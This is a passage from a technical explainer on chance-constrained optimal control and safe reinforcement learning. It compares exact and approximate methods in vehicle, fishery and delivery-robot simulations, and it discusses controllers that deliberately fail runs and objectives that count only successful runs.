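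Laurenti and Lahijanian proved that giving a policy memory or randomness does not raise the highest achievable safety probability. Both can still lower the cost of a policy that only has to meet a required safety probability.

### The savings in simulation

Schmid and colleagues compared the exact recursion with Ono and colleagues' approximation on a vehicle that moves at constant speed, chooses its heading and is subject to noise. The cost is the vehicle's squared distance from the origin, summed over the run. In the first test, both controllers kept 90% of runs safe, at an average cost of 7,260 for the exact method and 7,580 for the approximation. The approximation adds a penalty λ for every step in the forbidden area, so its controller leaves as fast as it can after straying in. The exact method applies the penalty only once, so its controller continues through the area.

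The difference between the exact method and the approximation grows as the safety requirement loosens. In a second test, the forbidden area covered the lowest-cost states. At a required safety probability of 60%, the exact method found a policy with a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the approximation. At 10%, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. Estimating the true safety of the approximate policies, instead of bounding it with Boole's inequality, reduced the 4,113 only to 3,330, so most of the excess came from penalizing every unsafe step.

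Penalizing each unsafe step can even make the approximation favor the less safe of two policies. Suppose that over three steps one policy has a 10% chance of leaving the limits at the first step and staying outside, while another has a 20% chance of leaving at the last step. Their expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2. If the policies perform equally well otherwise, the approximation ranks the second higher for any positive penalty, although it is twice as likely to fail.

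The third test was a fishery. The controller had to maximize the catch over 100 steps while keeping the stock above 13 units with probability 75%. Below that level the stock almost never recovers, even without fishing. The exact method caught 130.13 units on average and the approximation 121.69, about 7% less. The exact controller fished harder early on and, when a collapse was likely, fished for whatever remained. The approximate controller fished less until near the end, when a collapse would incur only a few steps of penalty, and then fished hard enough to cause one.

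### An exact solution by linear programming

Bisection reaches the optimum only in the limit. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) removes this limitation for systems with finitely many states and inputs. Like the linear programme of Schmid and Lygeros, it replaces the recursion with inequalities. The multiplier λ appears linearly in them, so the programme can optimise it together with the values J_k. This programme finds the right λ, but J_k may be too low at some states, and the controller could then choose poor inputs there. A second programme therefore fixes λ and computes J_k at those states. The method then finds the lowest-cost and the safest policies among those optimal for this λ, and mixes them if necessary.

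The paper also covers tasks with a target. The extra state is then 0 after a failure, 1 while the run is safe but has not reached the target, and 2 once it has. The test again used a vehicle, now with adjustable speed, on an 11 × 11 grid of positions for 15 steps. The cost was the total commanded speed.

| Task | Safest policy, success rate and cost | Required success rate | Cost of the optimal policy | Its success rate off the grid |
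|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the permitted region | 94.7%, 11.87 | 90% | 3.63 | 86.35% |
| Reach a target | 88.24%, 24.87 | 60% | 12.55 | 55.81% |
| Reach a target safely | 26.82%, 12.20 | 25% | 9.51 | 23.40% |

In the first task, accepting 4.7 percentage points more risk cut the cost by more than two thirds. The optimal policies met each requirement exactly on the grid, but all three fell short on the continuous system that the grid approximates, as the last column shows. A controller that uses all of the permitted risk leaves no margin for errors in its model. By contrast, the safest policy for the first task still achieved 92.72% on the continuous system.

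An engineer can restore the margin by requiring a higher safety probability on the grid. The 2026 paper proves how much higher is enough, using an error bound like the one Abate, Katoen and colleagues derived for finite chains. In its experiments, which use 0.2 × 0.2 cells, the bound on the lost probability is above 1,000. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing, and only simulation can show how safe the policies are.

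### Failing on purpose

In the one-step example, the optimal controller abandons half of its runs before they begin. This lowers the average cost, but each successful run still has a cost of 1.

The constraint permits this because it limits how often runs fail, without distinguishing accidental failures from deliberate ones. Wherever failing gives a better objective value than succeeding, an optimal controller can improve its result by deliberately using up the remaining permitted risk. Schmid and colleagues called such policies "controversial" in 2023 and wrote of "hedonistic behaviour" in 2024. Reinforcement learners sometimes exploit short-term rewards in a similar way early in training and stop once they have learned the optimal policy, but here the optimal policy itself produces the behaviour.

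Adding a fixed penalty for failure to the cost often does not change the optimal policy. In the one-step example, a penalty of 1 raises the average cost of every policy that can fail, but the lowest-cost policy that meets the requirement still chooses each input half of the time, because λ falls from 2 to 1 to offset the penalty. The controller tries every time only if the penalty exceeds 2, the original value of λ. The constraint is then unnecessary, and the engineer must again choose a penalty by hand.

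Deliberate failure is sometimes reasonable. Letting an office get three degrees too warm in summer saves energy, and the office can return to its normal temperature later. Schmid and colleagues consider the standard problem suitable when the system returns to its starting state after each run, the runs repeat indefinitely, and the limits no longer matter once a run has broken them. Their fishery example hardly fits this description, since nobody can reset a collapsed fish stock.

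### Counting only the successful runs

An airline has no use for the fuel it saves when an aircraft crashes. The 2026 paper therefore drops the cost of failed runs from the objective. It gives each run a weight a between 0 and 1, which the optimisation chooses together with the policy, and the problem becomes

minimise E[ a × total cost ], subject to E[ a × b(N) ] ≥ 1 − ε.

If a is always 1, this is the standard problem. For a given λ, the best choice is a = 1 for a run that succeeds with a cost below λ, and a = 0 for a run that fails or has a higher cost, so the controller gains nothing from failing at low cost.

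The 2026 rule leaves high-cost runs out of the average even if they stay safe. Counting every successful run would create a new incentive to fail, because the controller could remove a high-cost run from the average by crashing it.

The total cost of a run now determines whether it counts, so the controller must track the running cost as an additional state, which starts at zero and grows by c(x, u) at each step. With this state and a final decision about whether to count the run, dynamic programming and a search over λ work as before.

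The main illustration is a delivery robot that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle, with probability at least 60%, while using as little actuation as possible. The standard controller sometimes stays near the start instead of heading for the target, and otherwise takes a long, safe route. The new controller takes a shorter, riskier route. Over 1,000 simulations, successful runs used an average actuation of 21.8 under the standard controller and 19.7 under the new one, about 10% less.

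Four other courses, also with a required success rate of 60%, gave the following average costs.

| Course | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new | All runs, standard | All runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple with slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
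| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

The low cost of failed runs under the standard policy shows that most of those robots hardly moved. On the course with a narrow slit between obstacles, loosening the requirement only increased the number of robots that stayed at the start under this policy, without lowering the cost of successful deliveries. Under the new policy, allowing more risk did lower that cost. In another test with a slit, successful runs had an average cost of 16.99 at a success rate of 96% and 12.41 at 46%.

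The new policy costs more than the standard policy when failed runs are included, by 27% on the simple course. An operator who pays for every robot's batteries would therefore be better off with the standard policy.

The new policy may also cause more collisions. In these tests, a run fails if the robot hits an obstacle or does not arrive in time. Under the standard policy, runs fail mostly because the robot stays at home, while under the new one they fail because of risky manoeuvres near obstacles. If a crash is much worse than a missed delivery, the engineer should limit the probability of each separately, because they count equally in a single success probability.

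Another weakness is that runs no longer count once their cost exceeds λ, so an optimal controller need not keep them safe. More generally, policies with different safety probabilities can be equally good under the objective. In the one-step example, always choosing the input with cost 1 and choosing each input half of the time are both optimal for the new problem, but the first policy succeeds in 50% of runs and the second in 25%.

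Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to pick the safest of the optimal policies. As printed, it counts only the weighted runs, so both policies in the example score 0.25. It would have to count every safe run to separate them. They found no measurable ambiguity in their larger examples, because random disturbances almost always leave some chance of a safe run with a low objective value, which is worth protecting.

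Tracking the running total also makes the computation larger. Pairing the test grid's 2,500 positions with 225 possible totals gave 562,500 combinations. Solving the problem for one value of λ took 80 to 110 seconds.

### Learning with a price on safety

Reinforcement learning avoids the grid and does not need the transition probabilities. It can use the same price on safety, but the price has to change while the policy is still improving. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, start from a joint constraint and replace it with one on the average, over all steps, of the probability of being safe at each step. That average is an expected sum, which standard learning algorithms can handle as a reward. A *primal-dual* method then alternates between two updates:

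1. Adjust the policy to increase the reward plus λ for each safe step.
2. Raise λ if the policy is less safe than required, and lower it if the policy is safer.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the joint constraint holds if the average is at least 1 − ε/(N + 1), where N + 1 is the number of time points in the run. An average of 1 − ε would be too weak to guarantee this. The stricter condition limits the expected number of violations to ε, as in the method of Ono and colleagues, so it is cautious for the same reason.

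In tasks without a fixed end, learners usually *discount* later steps, giving each step slightly less weight than the one before, so the guarantee covers only a chosen initial period. With a discount factor of 0.95, a violation at step 100 has a weight of about 0.006. A joint safety probability of 99.9% up to that step therefore requires the discounted expected number of violations to stay below about six in a million, and a policy that safe may not exist.

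Paternain and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the right Lagrange multipliers lead to nearly the best policy that satisfies the averaged constraints, provided that the learner can represent a rich enough range of policies. To show that their algorithm finds such a policy, they assume that each round of learning ends close to the best policy for the current multipliers.

Their test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among five obstacles, with a required safety probability of 99.9% for each. Each obstacle had its own safety weight, and the final weights ranged from 1.128 for the easiest to 2.835 for the hardest. Using the lowest weight for all five left the robot less safe than required, while using the highest kept it safe but reduced its reward. The weights that the algorithm found avoided both problems and showed which obstacles restricted the robot most.

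The policy needed about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations to reach the required safety on average. A primal-dual method constrains only the final policy, so on a real robot the violations early in training would be collisions, which safety filters and safe-exploration methods try to prevent. The evidence that the final policy meets such a strict requirement is also weak. Even 500 test runs without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, only that the risk is below about 0.9%.

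Learning algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in the policy's parameters affects the objective. The averaged constraint was attractive because its gradient was already known. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived explicit gradients for the joint probability itself and tested them on a navigation problem. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses these gradients in a primal-dual algorithm and gives bounds showing that the joint constraint trades off reward and safety better than the cumulative one. The result of Schmid and colleagues implies that if a system can return to the permitted region after a violation, a learner that sees only the current state may miss the optimal policy, because that state does not show whether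 the run has already failed.

The 2026 paper compares learning with dynamic programming on the problem that counts only successful runs. The learner received the reward λ only at the end of a run in which the robot arrived safely, so it learned little from most early runs. Schmid and colleagues therefore first trained it to reach the target from random starting points with a high λ, then from the actual starting point, and finally lowered λ until about 60% of runs succeeded.

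On the simple course, the learned policy's successful runs had a lower cost than those of dynamic programming (15.30 compared with 16.23), but on the other three courses their cost was 14% to 32% higher. On the course with the slit, the learned policy never used the shortcut. Schmid and colleagues suspect that the training order caused this, because the learner began with a very safe policy and settled on a conservative route close to it. Judging by the published averages, the learned policy's success rate was also a few percentage points higher than that of dynamic programming on each course, which may explain a little of the extra cost.

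Training took between 91 and 132 minutes per course, so the learner was slower as well as usually worse. However, these courses have only two position coordinates, which suits dynamic programming. Because the problems are small enough to compute both policies, the comparison gives a rare measure of how far a learned policy can fall short of a near-optimal one.
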